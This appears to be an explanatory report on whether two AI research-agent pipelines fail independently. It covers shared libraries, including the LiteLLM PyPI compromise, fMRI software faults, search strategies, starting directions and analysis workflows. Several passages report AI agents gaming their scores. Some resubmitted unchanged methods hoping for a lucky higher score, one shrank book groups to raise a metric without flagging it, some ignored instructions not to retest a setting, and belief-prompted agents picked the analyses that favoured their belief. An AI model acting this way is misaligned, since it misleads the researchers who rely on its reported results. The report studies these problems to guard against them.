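EvalAgent also looked up current documentation for the libraries it used. Without this, Sonnet's failures rose from 14 to 32 and Haiku's from 15 to 21. A model's knowledge of a library comes from training data that may be out of date, and two pipelines that use the same model share the same gaps. Giving both pipelines current documentation makes such failures rarer, but the documentation service then becomes another shared component.

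Most of these failures were obvious because the program stopped with an error. Zhou and colleagues also tested a pipeline without EvalAgent's built-in guidance, in which the model made a plan and then wrote the code. That code handled errors so broadly that it often kept running but gave a score of zero on every measure, and two pipelines that both did this would agree perfectly.

### The LiteLLM compromise

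On 24 March 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public index from which most Python users install packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the code could steal passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets from the machines that installed it.

Many teams that never chose LiteLLM were at risk because other packages install it as a dependency. Comet's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* lists CrewAI, DSPy, Browser-Use, Agno and Mem0 among its direct dependents. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* counted 2,337 packages with a direct dependency and found that 88% of them allowed the malicious versions. Packages that depended on LiteLLM only indirectly would add to that number.

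Accounts differ on how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM gives about 40 minutes, and FutureSearch gives 46 minutes, with 46,996 downloads. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives two hours and 32 minutes, with more than 119,000 downloads. The download counts differ mostly because the time periods do. PyPI is probably the better source for both figures because it operates the index.

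The version a team received depended on how it installed its software. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations took the newest version. Teams that had pinned an older version (set their software to install only that version) were safe, as were users of LiteLLM's official Docker image (a ready-made copy of the program with its dependencies). If one team had rebuilt the two pipelines in the tree above that morning, they would have shared its installation policy as well as the package. Both would have received the malicious code if the team always installed the newest versions, and neither would have if it had pinned its versions earlier.

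The known damage was theft, but the attack could still have stopped both pipelines at once, because LiteLLM told affected users to replace every credential on their machines. A different attack on the same package could alter the text that passes between the scaffold and the model, which would be much harder to notice and could distort both pipelines' results.

PyPI recommends lock files, which record the exact version and a checksum of every package, and waiting, for example, three days before installing a new release. Both measures protect against a malicious release that someone discovers quickly. But two pipelines locked to the same version of a package share every bug in it. Locking them to different versions, both past the waiting period, keeps most of the protection and may reveal a bug that exists in only one. This is a weaker change than using a different library, because most of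 the code is still the same. PyPI also advises checking for known vulnerabilities, because waiting can delay urgent security fixes.

### Three brain-imaging packages with the same weakness

Packages with no code in common can still rest on the same mistaken assumption. A well-known example comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. In *Cluster Failure*, Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016) tested the three main packages for analysing fMRI scans, SPM, FSL and AFNI. They took resting scans of 499 healthy people and analysed them as if the people had been performing a task, so any activity the analysis linked to the task was a false positive.

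Eklund and colleagues ran about three million such analyses of randomly chosen groups. The tests should have produced a false positive in 5% of them, but for tests that look for clusters of neighbouring active points, the rate reached 70% in some settings. The main reason was that the similarity between neighbouring points fades more slowly with distance in real scans than the standard formula implies, so large clusters arise by chance more often than the tests allow for. A permutation test, which reshuffles the data to see how large chance clusters become, mostly stayed close to 5%.

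The study also found a bug in AFNI that had made its cluster test too lenient for 15 years. A comparison with SPM or FSL could in principle have exposed the bug, because only AFNI had it. All three packages shared the faulty assumption, however, so a cluster that passed the test in two of them was weaker evidence than it seemed. The study measured each package's false-positive rate, but not how often two packages reported the same false cluster.

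*Exploring the Impact of Analysis Software on Task fMRI Results* (Bowring, Maumet and Nichols, 2019) used the same three packages to reanalyse real experiments from three published studies, following the published methods as closely as each package allowed. The results were broadly similar, but the regions that counted as significant often differed. Their overlap between packages, measured by the Dice coefficient, ranged from 0 to 0.684, where 1 means the regions are identical and 0 means they do not overlap. For two regions of equal size, a coefficient of 0.684 means they share about two thirds of their area.

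The packages align the scans, model the noise and handle the edges of the brain differently, and several of those methods may be defensible, so these differences don't show that any package was wrong. Significance also depends on a cut-off. A point that scores just above it in one package and just below it in another counts as active in only the first, even though the underlying results are nearly the same.

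We can tell a fault from a legitimate difference in method by testing on data with a known answer. A faulty method gives wrong answers more often than it should. If two sound methods pass this test but disagree about a real experiment, the disagreement shows how far the conclusion depends on the choice of method. A team should then report the range of results instead of searching for the pipeline that failed. In the fMRI studies, the resting scans revealed a fault that comparing the packages on real experiments could not have established.

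### A dependency audit

Before comparing any results, a team can find much of the overlap between two pipelines by listing all the software in each. The team should make these lists after a run, because agents often install packages as they work. Each list should include the scaffold's packages and all transitive dependencies, with exact versions, and any routines the agent wrote itself. Python's own package list leaves out compiled libraries such as OpenBLAS, but NumPy can show which linear-algebra library it uses.

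Next, the team finds the items that appear on both lists. It should match packages by the name used to install them, not the name used to import them, since the two can differ. Latendresse and colleagues encountered this with scikit-learn, which programs import as "sklearn". An item still counts as shared if the versions differ, but the team should note the difference. In the example pipelines, the shared items are LiteLLM, SciPy, NumPy and OpenBLAS.

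A real pair of pipelines may share a hundred packages or more, most of which do not matter much. A package that draws progress bars, for example, cannot easily change a p-value. The team should start with the packages that feed directly into the reported number and could be wrong without causing an error. The table applies this criterion to the example.

| Shared item | Likely effect of a fault | Replacement or separate test |
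|---|---|---|
| SciPy | A plausible but wrong p-value | Compute the same statistic in R |
| OpenBLAS | Wrong coefficients, perhaps only on some processors | Run one pipeline with another linear-algebra library |
| NumPy | Wrong values, or an error | Recalculate key totals and averages in R |
| LiteLLM | Usually an error or a missing response | Connect one pipeline directly to the model's provider |

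This ranking is a judgement. Thousands of projects use SciPy's common tests every day, so a serious bug in one of them would probably not last long, while a rarely used function deserves more suspicion. LiteLLM could rank higher in some pipelines because it has an option to silently drop settings that a model does not support, so an agent could run with different settings from those its developers intended.

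If a shared item has a good alternative, it is best to replace the item in one pipeline. The team should then list the packages again, because the replacement may rely on the same underlying software, and check that the agent's code uses the replacement. If there is no good alternative, the team can test the shared item on its own, for example by simulating data with a known effect and checking that the analysis recovers it.

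Most projects can also run a version of the resting-scan test. In the trial with 50 patients, the team could randomly reassign the labels "treated" and "untreated" 1,000 times and rerun the analysis each time. Since the labels no longer mean anything, a sound test at the 5% level should find a significant effect about 50 times. The analysis that counts 100 measurements as 100 patients would find one about 170 times. For this to work, both measurements of a patient must get the same new label. If the team shuffles the 100 measurements separately, it repeats the agent's mistake, and the test won't expose the faulty analysis.

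## Changing the search strategy and the starting direction

In open-ended research, an agent may run a hundred experiments, and each result affects what it tries next. Two pipelines that share no libraries can still spend all their time on the same idea. A team can try to make them explore different ideas by changing the search strategy or giving each pipeline a different starting direction. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 tested these changes, mostly to see whether they improve results. They provide much less evidence on whether two pipelines would make the same mistakes.

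### Four search strategies

Suppose an agent starts with a working program that trains an image classifier and tries to make the classifier more accurate. In each experiment, it changes the program, trains the classifier and gets a score.

Greedy hill-climbing stores only the best program so far. The agent changes that program, keeps the new version if its score is higher, and otherwise goes back to the old one. The agent can therefore drop a promising approach after a single bad result. Andrej Karpathy's Autoresearch program works this way.

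Best-first tree search stores every version in a tree that links each one to the version it came from. The agent then tries to improve the highest-scoring version. It never deletes a branch, but a branch gets no more experiments while another scores higher. AI Scientist v2 searches this way in four stages, from a basic implementation to a final refinement, and adds a written summary of past experiments to the model's prompt. AIDE starts its tree from several separate drafts, and sometimes repairs a broken version instead of improving the best one.

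Monte Carlo tree search also stores a tree, along with the average score in each branch and the number of visits to it. Starting from the root, it takes the branch with the highest value of

average score + c × √(ln N / n)

at every fork, where N is the number of visits to the fork, n is the number of visits to the branch, and c sets how strongly the search favours neglected branches. Suppose c is 1 and the search has visited one branch eight times, with an average score of 0.6, and another twice, with an average of 0.3. Their values are 1.14 and 1.37, so the next experiment goes to the weaker branch.

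*MARS* (Chen, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) adapts this method to research agents. The system stops working on a version after a fixed number of attempts to improve it, and limits the number of repairs to a version that crashes. If the best score has not risen for a while, it writes a new program from scratch. It also takes running time into account, so a fast program can beat a slightly more accurate one that takes hours longer.

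Evolutionary search stores a population of programs and creates new ones by modifying its members. OpenEvolve divides its population into "islands", each with a grid of 25 cells that sorts programs by their length and by how much their code differs from that of other programs. A new program only has to outscore the program in its own cell, so an unusual program can stay in the population with a mediocre score. OpenEvolve takes 70% of the programs it modifies from an archive of the best and picks most of the rest at random. Neighbouring islands occasionally exchange their top programs.

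The branches of one search are not independent pipelines. MARS records lessons from its experiments for later use, and 63% of the lessons it used came from a different branch. A false lesson could spread between branches in the same way.

### How greedy and branching search get stuck

Suppose the classifier starts with a score of 50, and the agent can run eight experiments. The agent can either tune the current model, which adds 2 points per experiment up to a maximum of 60, or replace it, which at first lowers the score to 45. The next two experiments on the new model raise the score to 55 and then to 65, its maximum.

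A greedy search tunes the old model until the score reaches 60. If it then tries the new model, the score falls to 45, so it discards the change. It stays at 60 no matter how many experiments it has left. A search that alternates between two branches spends four experiments on each. It gets 58 from the old model and 65 from the new one, so it returns the new one.

Even though it stores a tree, a strict best-first search that starts with one version of each model would also end at 60, because the new model's score of 45 is never the highest in the tree. To reach 65, the search would need a rule that sends some experiments to weaker branches, as Monte Carlo tree search does.

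The result changes if tuning the old model never stops helping. With twelve experiments, the greedy search reaches 74. The alternating search uses half of its experiments on the new model, which soon stops improving at 65. The other half get the old model only to 62, so the search returns the new model's 65.

### Six agents on 18 tasks

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, May 2026) compared six research agents on 18 machine-learning tasks. In each task, an agent has to improve a standard method, for example by making an image classifier more accurate. All six agents used GPT-5.4, the same code editor and the same system for running experiments. Each ran three times on every task, with 100 experiments per run, for 324 runs in total. The agents kept their own prompts and memory, so they differed in more than their search rules.

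The score is the improvement on held-out test data as a share of the metric's full range. For accuracy, 0.10 means ten percentage points. Three tasks have no natural worst value and use a different scale. The table shows average scores, including three tasks on which the agents differed sharply.

| Agent | Search strategy | All 18 tasks | Solo-learn | Opacus | PrivacyMeter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
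| AI Scientist v2 | Best-first tree | 0.193 | 0.113 | 0.000 | 0.482 |
| Autoresearch | Greedy | 0.192 | 0.003 | 0.054 | 0.575 |
| AIDE | Tree with several drafts | 0.178 | 0.069 | 0.006 | 0.530 |
| OpenEvolve | Evolutionary | 0.151 | 0.093 | 0.003 | 0.032 |
| AI Scientist v1 | Separate chains of experiments | 0.132 | 0.076 | 0.000 | 0.008 |
| AIRA | Monte Carlo tree | 0.132 | 0.066 | 0.000 | 0.011 |

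The simplest strategy almost matched the most elaborate one, but the averages depend heavily on a few tasks. PrivacyMeter, in which the agent must make it harder to tell which images a classifier was trained on, accounts for almost three quarters of Autoresearch's lead over OpenEvolve.

Zou and colleagues suggest that greedy search works best when opportunities are dense, meaning that many small changes raise the score. When opportunities are sparse, a search that keeps several approaches alive should do better, as in the toy example. They split the tasks into two groups of nine according to how quickly scores rose as the agents' code moved away from the original. Autoresearch had the highest average on the dense tasks, 0.349. On the sparse tasks it averaged 0.035, compared with 0.067 for AI Scientist v2 and 0.062 for OpenEvolve.

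This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The density measure comes from the same runs it is supposed to explain. About 60% of AI Scientist v2's lead over Autoresearch on the sparse tasks also comes from one task, ColoredMNIST, where its results varied greatly from run to run.

### Do the strategies fail on different tasks?

On some tasks, one agent clearly fails where another succeeds. In Solo-learn, the agent has to improve a method that learns from unlabelled images. Autoresearch gained almost nothing in any of its three runs, while AI Scientist v2 gained about 11 points in every run. In Opacus, which involves training a classifier under a privacy guarantee, AI Scientist v2 never beat the original method, while Autoresearch gained about 5 points. The repeated runs provide a baseline for rerunning the same agent, and they show that another Autoresearch run on Solo-learn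 would probably not have helped, whereas changing the agent did.

The pattern across all 18 tasks is less clear. FML-bench has no pass mark, so here an agent fails a task if its average is less than half that of the best agent. AI Scientist v2 then fails three tasks and Autoresearch fails five, with none in common. If their failures were independent, they would share 0.8 failed tasks on average, and none 35% of the time. This pass mark also makes shared failures less likely, because the best agent on each task always passes.

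An oracle that picks the best run for each task would score 0.245 with the three AI Scientist v2 runs and 0.272 with the three Autoresearch runs added. This increase doesn't settle the question either, because most of it could come from having more runs. Judging by how much AI Scientist v2's results varied, six runs of it alone would probably reach 0.26 or 0.27. On a task about learning new categories without forgetting old ones, for example, its best run scored 0.727 and the other two averaged 0.160.

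These are also failures to find an improvement, not false claims, so they provide little evidence of how often two agents would report the same wrong conclusion.

### Changing course when a search stalls

A single pipeline can also change its strategy partway through. Zou and colleagues built AdaptiveSearch, which begins as a greedy search and switches after 50 consecutive experiments without a meaningful gain. It then takes turns extending up to three of the best programs so far. The first new idea in each branch must use a different mechanism from the others, so adjusting a setting does not count.

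AdaptiveSearch scored 0.208 on the 18 tasks and was among the top two agents on both the dense and the sparse ones. Its lead of 0.015 over AI Scientist v2 is small, though, because variation between runs gives AI Scientist v2's average a standard error of about 0.013. AdaptiveSearch also relied on a setting that the researchers had calibrated for each task with data from the earlier 324 runs.

Searches stall in commercial use too. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve weeks of running research agents on two book-recommendation systems at Amazon. In one run, an agent spent five experiments in a row on minor changes to an earlier design, all with nearly the same score. Agents also repeated known failures. One setting had caused problems before, but the agent tested it again at least six times, despite instructions not to.

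For the system whose experiments took 9 to 19 hours each, the team already had a main agent that wrote the training program and another that fixed its bugs. It added a third, the Criticizer, which suggests a different direction in a few sentences, but only if the best score has risen by less than 8% over five experiments. In one case, it wrote that the problem was how the system represented its input data, not the model. Over the next three experiments, the share of customers' next purchases that appeared among six recommendations rose from 5.48% to 5.98%.

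Chandran and colleagues credit the Criticizer with this gain, but acknowledge they had no controlled comparison. The same program's score varied by about 0.28 points depending on which day's purchases they used for testing. The Criticizer also ran on Claude Opus 4.6, while the main agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the new direction came from a different model.

### Two measures of diversity

Zou and colleagues found no sign that agents with more varied ideas did better. They should have done better if different strategies help by producing different ideas. The study measured variety by grouping similar versions of each program and dividing the number of groups by the number of working experiments. This measure's correlation with the final score was 0.012, practically zero. Agents whose code moved further from the original did slightly better, as did those that kept moving in a consistent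 direction.

Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025), in *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, came to the opposite conclusion. The team, mostly at Meta, analysed 11,000 runs on 75 data-science competitions, with six models in two scaffolds. For the first five ideas in each run, they recorded which type of model the agent planned to train, such as a decision tree or a neural network. They calculated the entropy of these plans, which is 0 bits if every plan uses the same type and 2 bits if they are spread evenly over four types. Agents with higher entropy won more medals.

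That correlation is weak evidence, because the stronger language models also had the more varied plans. The team therefore ran an experiment with one model, DeepSeek R1, on 22 of the competitions. They told some agents to propose similar ideas and removed the parts of those agents' prompts that encouraged variety. The share of tasks in which an agent planned no more than two types of model rose from 40% to 70%. The share of attempts that won a medal fell by 6.9 percentage points with greedy search and by 8.4 with Monte Carlo tree search.

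About half of that drop came from two competitions that involved rewriting text in a standard form. Agents with less varied ideas kept trying to use T5, a language model, and running out of time. Agents with more varied ideas sometimes failed with T5 too, but they avoided repeating that failure by also trying methods they could get to work.

Differences between the studies could explain why their findings appear to conflict. Audran-Reiss and colleagues measured the diversity of plans before the agent had written any code, while FML-bench measures the diversity of the code from every working experiment. FML-bench also gives agents a working program to start from, so they are less likely to end up with nothing. Only Audran-Reiss and colleagues changed the amount of diversity. The FML-bench correlation pools all 18 tasks, whose average scores range from about 0.01 to 0.9, and such large differences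 between tasks could hide a benefit of diversity within each task.

The Meta experiment is therefore better evidence of causation, although the new prompt may have changed other things besides the ideas. The measured size of the effect may also be out of date. Audran-Reiss and colleagues expect variety to matter less as protection against coding failures as models get better at coding, though it may still help agents explore.

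### Nine copies with different starting directions

Teams can also vary the ideas directly by giving each copy of a pipeline a different starting point. Wen, Qiu and colleagues did this at Anthropic with nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The agents had to find a way to train a strong language model using only a weaker model's labels, which were often wrong. Each method's score is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

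Each agent received a deliberately vague direction, such as using tools that examine a model's inner workings or giving some training examples more weight than others. The agents could read one another's findings and code. They worked for a combined 800 hours over five days, which cost about $18,000, and their best method scored 0.97. Two human researchers had spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and reached 0.23.

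A second team of nine agents had no assigned directions. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that these agents reached almost three times the human score, which puts them a little below 0.69. Wen and colleagues sorted the ideas into eleven families and found that the undirected agents quickly concentrated on a few, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. The directed agents kept exploring a wider range.

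The difference in scores is large, but the experiment compared only one team of each kind. Agents that share their findings do not count as nine separate trials, because a lucky discovery by one can help all the others. The experiment also cannot show whether the undirected agents converged because instances of one model prefer the same ideas or because they copied each other.

More detailed guidance made the agents perform worse. In early tests, Wen and colleagues had them follow a fixed sequence of steps: propose an idea, plan, code, run a short trial, then train in full. Agents did better without this sequence because they could first run a small experiment to check the assumption behind an idea. Giving them a long list of specific ideas also worked badly, because many of the ideas failed in practice and the list was heavily skewed towards self-training. These findings come from development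 logs, and the team did not confirm them at full scale.

The winning methods did not always work elsewhere. The best one scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, while the second best scored 0.75 on mathematics and made results worse on programming. The team also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training system and found no significant improvement.

### Directions written by people

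In an August 2026 follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner found no benefit from starting directions. They had teams of five agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, look for training methods that make small language models less prone to problems such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users even when the users are wrong). They also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with experience in AI safety.

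Thirty runs each started from one of these human ideas, and in another thirty the agents chose their own direction. Agents in the first group had to try the human idea before changing or abandoning it. Both groups performed about equally well. Assigning a different human idea to each of five agents did not help either. The range of ideas in a run shrank slightly over time while scores continued to rise.

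This is consistent with the earlier experiment, where agents received vague directions and had to work out the details themselves. In the follow-up, the agents given a human idea received a finished proposal. Every team in the follow-up also began with the same survey of published methods, so the agents without a human idea were better informed than the undirected agents in the first experiment, and a starting direction had less to add.

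The survey may also have made agents more alike. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach based on one well-known paper. For power-seeking, 95% trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. When Chen and colleagues required agents to propose more novel methods, scores on the target benchmarks were at least as good. In separate simulated conversations, the novel method did much better on power-seeking but worse on sycophancy.

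### Finding a good idea and judging it correctly

Wider search improves coverage, the chance that at least one run finds a good idea. If each of nine independent runs has a 20% chance of finding one, at least one succeeds 87% of the time. If all nine pursue the same idea, the chance that any succeeds may stay close to 20%. Different starting directions can therefore be very useful even if every agent judges its results the same way.

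Checking a result with a second pipeline requires that the two pipelines rarely accept the same wrong result. In the toy example, suppose the image files' names reveal the correct labels, so a program that reads the names scores 90. Greedy search and the other three strategies would reach such a program by different routes, but each would keep it as soon as it found it, because all four treat a higher score as an improvement.

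A wider search also makes it more likely that some run will find such a flaw. If each of nine directions has a 5% chance of finding one, the chance that at least one does is 37%, and that direction's inflated score may well beat the legitimate scores. Wen and colleagues' agents found several flaws that the researchers had not foreseen. For example, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it ignored the weak teacher.

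The score may also be a poor measure of what the team wants. In Amazon's second system, an agent learned to group similar books. It could raise its main score by making the groups smaller, until many held just one book and were useless for browsing. Chandran and colleagues had to add a limit and another measure because the agent never flagged a problem with the score. The score would have rewarded smaller groups under a different search strategy too.

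Two searches can make similar errors even when their measurements are independent and the scoring has no defect. Suppose a pipeline tests 150 equally good methods, and random variation in the scores has a standard deviation of 2 points. The best score will be about 5 points too high on average because it is the highest of 150. A second pipeline with a different strategy and separate data would also report a gain of about 5 points, and the match would look like confirmation.

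Amazon's best program shows a milder version of this. Its reported result, 6.90%, came from the most favourable of eleven test dates, and the average was 6.18%. Chen and colleagues warn that their top scores are also biased upwards. Some of their agents deliberately exploited this by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, which accounted for 26 of the 39 confirmed cases of cheating. A team can remove the bias by testing the chosen method again on new data and reporting only that result.

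Agreement on a method is weak evidence too. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent idea were both to train the model to give the same honest answer with and without pressure from the user. The approach could be a good one, but the agreement could also come from shared reading. Both proposals cited some of the same papers, and the human researchers were allowed to use AI assistants to search the literature.

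To measure how independently two pipelines judge results, a team would have to hold the idea fixed. It could give both pipelines the same finished results, plant a fault in some of them, and count how often both accept a faulty one. Two runs of one pipeline would provide the baseline. None of these studies did this, but FML-bench comes closest because it records the gap between each agent's score on the data used during the search and its score on the test data. The average gap ranged from 0.025 for AI Scientist v2 to 0.045 for OpenEvolve, but the published averages do not show whether the agents misjudged their programs on the same tasks.

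## Changing the decomposition plan and the analysis workflow

Some research questions leave little room for a search. A team estimating how much a treatment helps, for example, may have only one dataset and one number to find. Two pipelines can still reach that number through different decomposition plans, with different steps or a different order. An agent can make a mistake in any step and may notice it in any intermediate result, so a different plan could change which errors a pipeline makes and which it catches.

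### How errors pass through a plan

*Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) divides working out the value-added tax on a sale into five steps: classifying the product, deciding which country's rules apply, finding the rate, checking for exemptions, and deciding whether the buyer must pay the tax instead of the seller. If each step is right for 95% of sales, all five are right for 77% of sales when their errors are independent, and for 95% when they all fail on the same sales.

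Errors in such a chain are rarely independent, because a wrong classification can spoil the four later steps. For the same reason, two pipelines that both start by misclassifying the product will probably both get the tax wrong, even if their plans differ in the later steps.

A pipeline can also fail because its plan is wrong. In the multi-agent systems studied in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), the agents that planned and assigned the work caused 18% to 29% of failures, and a bad division of the work often became visible only much later in the run. In most failures in *PHMForge* (2026), a benchmark on predicting faults in industrial machines, each tool call was correct but the calls came in the wrong order.

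A more detailed plan gives a team more intermediate results to compare, which can show where two pipelines diverged if their final numbers disagree. *OrchestraBench* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 solve arithmetic problems such as (3 + 4) × (6 − 2) in either one step or three. The three-step plan produced all the intermediate results, while the one-step plan produced only 37% of them. Both plans gave the right answer every time, so the test provides no evidence about shared failures.

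### One treatment effect, two plans

Suppose 400 of 2,000 patients with back pain took an exercise course, and some clinics recommended it more than others. Six months later, every patient rated their pain from 0 to 100. The course lowered pain by 5 points on average for those who took it, but the team does not know this.

One plan is to clean the data, match each patient who took the course with a similar patient who did not, and fit a regression to the matched pairs. Another is to start with a simulation, in which the agent writes a program that creates artificial patients for whom the course has a known effect of 5 points. The agent checks that its analysis recovers the 5 points, then runs the same analysis on the real data.

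| Error | Clean, match, regress | Simulate, then fit |
|---|---|---|
| The agent treats 999, the code for "no answer", as a pain score | Exposed by a range check during cleaning | Exposed only if the agent compares the simulated data with the real data |
| Course patients had more pain to begin with, and the analysis ignores this | Exposed by comparing the groups after matching | Exposed only if simulated patients in more pain choose the course more often |
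| The code subtracts the two groups in the wrong order | Missed | Exposed, because a 5-point drop comes back as a rise |
| The analysis adjusts for how much patients walk, which the course itself increased | Missed | Exposed if the simulated course also makes patients walk more |
| The analysis ignores similarities between patients at one clinic | Missed | Exposed if the simulation includes them, because too many confidence intervals miss the true effect |
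| The data file lists dropouts as having finished the course | Missed | Missed |
| More motivated patients chose the course, and nobody recorded motivation | Missed | Missed |

Neither plan can expose the last two errors, because both plans depend on the same file and nothing in it reveals either error. A simulation could show how much bias unrecorded motivation might cause, but not whether it actually caused any.

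The "if" in several cells matters when the same model carries out both plans. Suppose walking accounts for 2 of the 5 points, and the model fails to identify that the course makes people walk more. In the matching plan, it adjusts for walking and gets an effect of 3. In the simulation plan, it leaves out the link between the course and walking, so its test recovers the full 5 points and seems to confirm the analysis. It then gets 3 on the real data, so both pipelines report the same wrong number.

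The plans can also disagree when neither is wrong, because they can measure the effect on different groups of patients. Perhaps 100 of the 400 course patients were in such severe pain that they have no match, and the matching plan drops them. If the course lowered pain by 6 points for the other 300 and by 2 points for these 100, the matching plan gives an average reduction of 6 points and a plan that keeps everyone gives 5.

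### Many analysts with the same data

Researchers have studied this kind of disagreement by giving many teams the same data and question. In a 2018 study, 29 teams tested whether soccer referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) reports that the teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, where 1 means no difference. In a 2022 study, 73 teams tested whether immigration reduces support for social policy and disagreed even on the direction of the effect.

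In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) replaced the teams with AI agents. They ran two Claude and two Qwen models in the same scaffold on the soccer data, data from a trial of AI help for programmers, and US election surveys. The task fixed the quantity to estimate, but each agent decided how to clean the data and which statistical model to fit. They used five versions of the prompt, ranging from one that expressed scepticism about the hypothesis to one that ordered the agent to find the strongest support for it. An AI auditor accepted 3,303 of the 4,946 runs.

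Even among accepted runs, agents often reached opposite conclusions. The share that supported the hypothesis differed between the most sceptical and most confirmation-seeking prompts by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Prompts that only described the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made a modest difference. The two confirmation-seeking prompts also changed the workflow by telling agents to try many analyses and present the most favourable one, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the workflow from that of the stated goal.

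Some of the disagreement between workflows would occur even if the workflow stayed the same. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) ran 48 combinations of model, prompt and temperature (which controls how random a model's choice of words is) ten times each on one data-analysis task. Runs with identical settings sometimes produced substantively different results. Some runs reached different conclusions even at a temperature of zero, where the model should nearly always choose the same words. Any comparison of workflows therefore needs a baseline that measures how much repeated runs of the same workflow disagree.

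### Claude Code and Codex on immigration

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave the immigration question to Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and to Codex with GPT-5.5. Each agent ran 20 times with the same prompt and survey data. Claude Code fitted an average of 52.9 versions of the analysis per run, and Codex fitted 17.9. A sample of 20 human teams averaged 15.9.

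That nearly threefold difference is in the number of analyses each agent tried, but one agent could try many close variants of the same idea. Alizadeh and colleagues therefore also coded every analysis for 174 yes-or-no choices, such as whether it included a certain country. They scored the similarity of each pair of analyses as the number of choices both had made divided by the number made in at least one of them.

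| Pair of analyses | Median similarity |
|---|---|
| Both from Codex | 0.70 |
| One from each agent | 0.55 |
| Both from Claude Code | about 0.45 |
| Both from human teams | about 0.45 |
| One from Codex, one from a human team | 0.45 |
| One from Claude Code, one from a human team | 0.38 |

By this measure, Claude Code's analyses were about as varied as those of the human teams, and Codex's were much more alike. The two agents also resembled each other more than either resembled the human teams. Many of the pairs come from within a single run, so the scores do not measure how similar the final results of two separate runs would be.

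The varied methods mostly led to the same conclusion. Claude Code found no support for the hypothesis in 18 of 20 runs and Codex in 17 of 20. The human teams mostly agreed, with only 8 of 72 declaring support. On one outcome, a scale combining several survey questions, both agents' estimates differed from the human ones in the same direction. Alizadeh and colleagues suspect that both agents tended to build the scale from a more uniform set of questions than people did. A team comparing only these two agents would not have noticed that tendency.

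### Six questions about a stock fund

*When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) is modeled on a human study in which 164 finance teams tested hypotheses about market quality. The pilot ran 150 Claude Code agents, 100 with Sonnet 4.6 and 50 with Opus 4.6. Each agent tested six hypotheses about trading in a large US stock fund from 2015 to 2024, including whether its volume and its efficiency had changed.

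Whether agents measured volume in dollars or in shares explained 95% of the variance in their volume estimates. Agents that used dollars found that volume grew by 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it shrank by 4.6%. Both can be right, because the fund's shares became more expensive. Among agents that made the same choice, the middle half of the estimates lay within a quarter of a percentage point of each other.

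The choice of model strongly affected these decisions. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents used autocorrelation, which shows how well past price changes predict later ones. All 50 Opus agents used variance ratios, which compare price swings over short and long periods. Two random Sonnet agents would therefore use the same measure at least 76% of the time, while a Sonnet agent and an Opus agent would do so at most 13% of the time. Rerunning the pipeline with Opus would not have checked an Opus result with a different measure.

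All 150 agents also estimated each trend with an ordinary regression, whereas 58% of the human teams had worked with relative changes. Gao and Xiao point out that they may have encouraged this by asking for an average change per year in their instructions. If so, other models and scaffolds given the same instructions could make the same choice.

As a further check, 35 Codex agents followed the same protocol with OpenAI models. Both they and the 150 Claude agents found a median fall of 6.2% a year in the gap between buying and selling prices. However, 34 of the Codex agents measured volume in shares, compared with 60 of the Claude agents. Because the check changed both the scaffold and the model, this difference can't be attributed to either one alone.

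Gao and Xiao (2026), in *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, had agents re-estimate the main claims of 324 published papers in many defensible ways. For 16% of the claims with a stated direction, a single choice decided the result, meaning that the claim held in at least half of the analyses under one option and in at most a tenth under another. The most influential choice was most often how to define the outcome, which a plan may fix before the analysis starts. A second plan that changes ten minor steps but makes the same decisive choice would probably give the same answer as the first.

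To find out whether two workflows made different choices, a team has to read the workflows' code. Balaji and colleagues built a tool that extracts the choices from code and written reports, because agents make some "silent" decisions that appear only in the code.

### Choosing an analysis after seeing the results

The order of steps also affects how easily a preferred answer can influence the analysis. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, tested this with agents that differed only in a short statement of belief. All ran Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code and followed the same plan. Each agent fitted ten analyses in each of ten rounds, saw the results after every round, and then chose one of the 100 to report. The study covered four research questions, with 20 agents for each of two opposing beliefs.

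In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got almost the same results. The gap then widened from round to round and grew again when they chose which analysis to report. On immigration, the final gap was 72% as large as the one between human researchers with opposing views. One agent accepted a negative estimate as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. Another, with the opposite belief, got nearly the same estimate, attributed it to differences between countries and added more controls.

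Alizadeh and colleagues also told some agents to believe that immigration reduces support for social policy, but found no change in the average estimate. This may be due to a difference in workflow, since they averaged all the analyses in a run, while Miao and colleagues looked at the one analysis an agent selected after seeing 100. The studies also used different models, and Alizadeh and colleagues compared the belief with a neutral prompt instead of the opposite belief.

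Simulating first could help here, because the agent can settle on an analysis before it sees any real estimate. But if it is allowed to revise the analysis afterwards, it can still drift in the same way.

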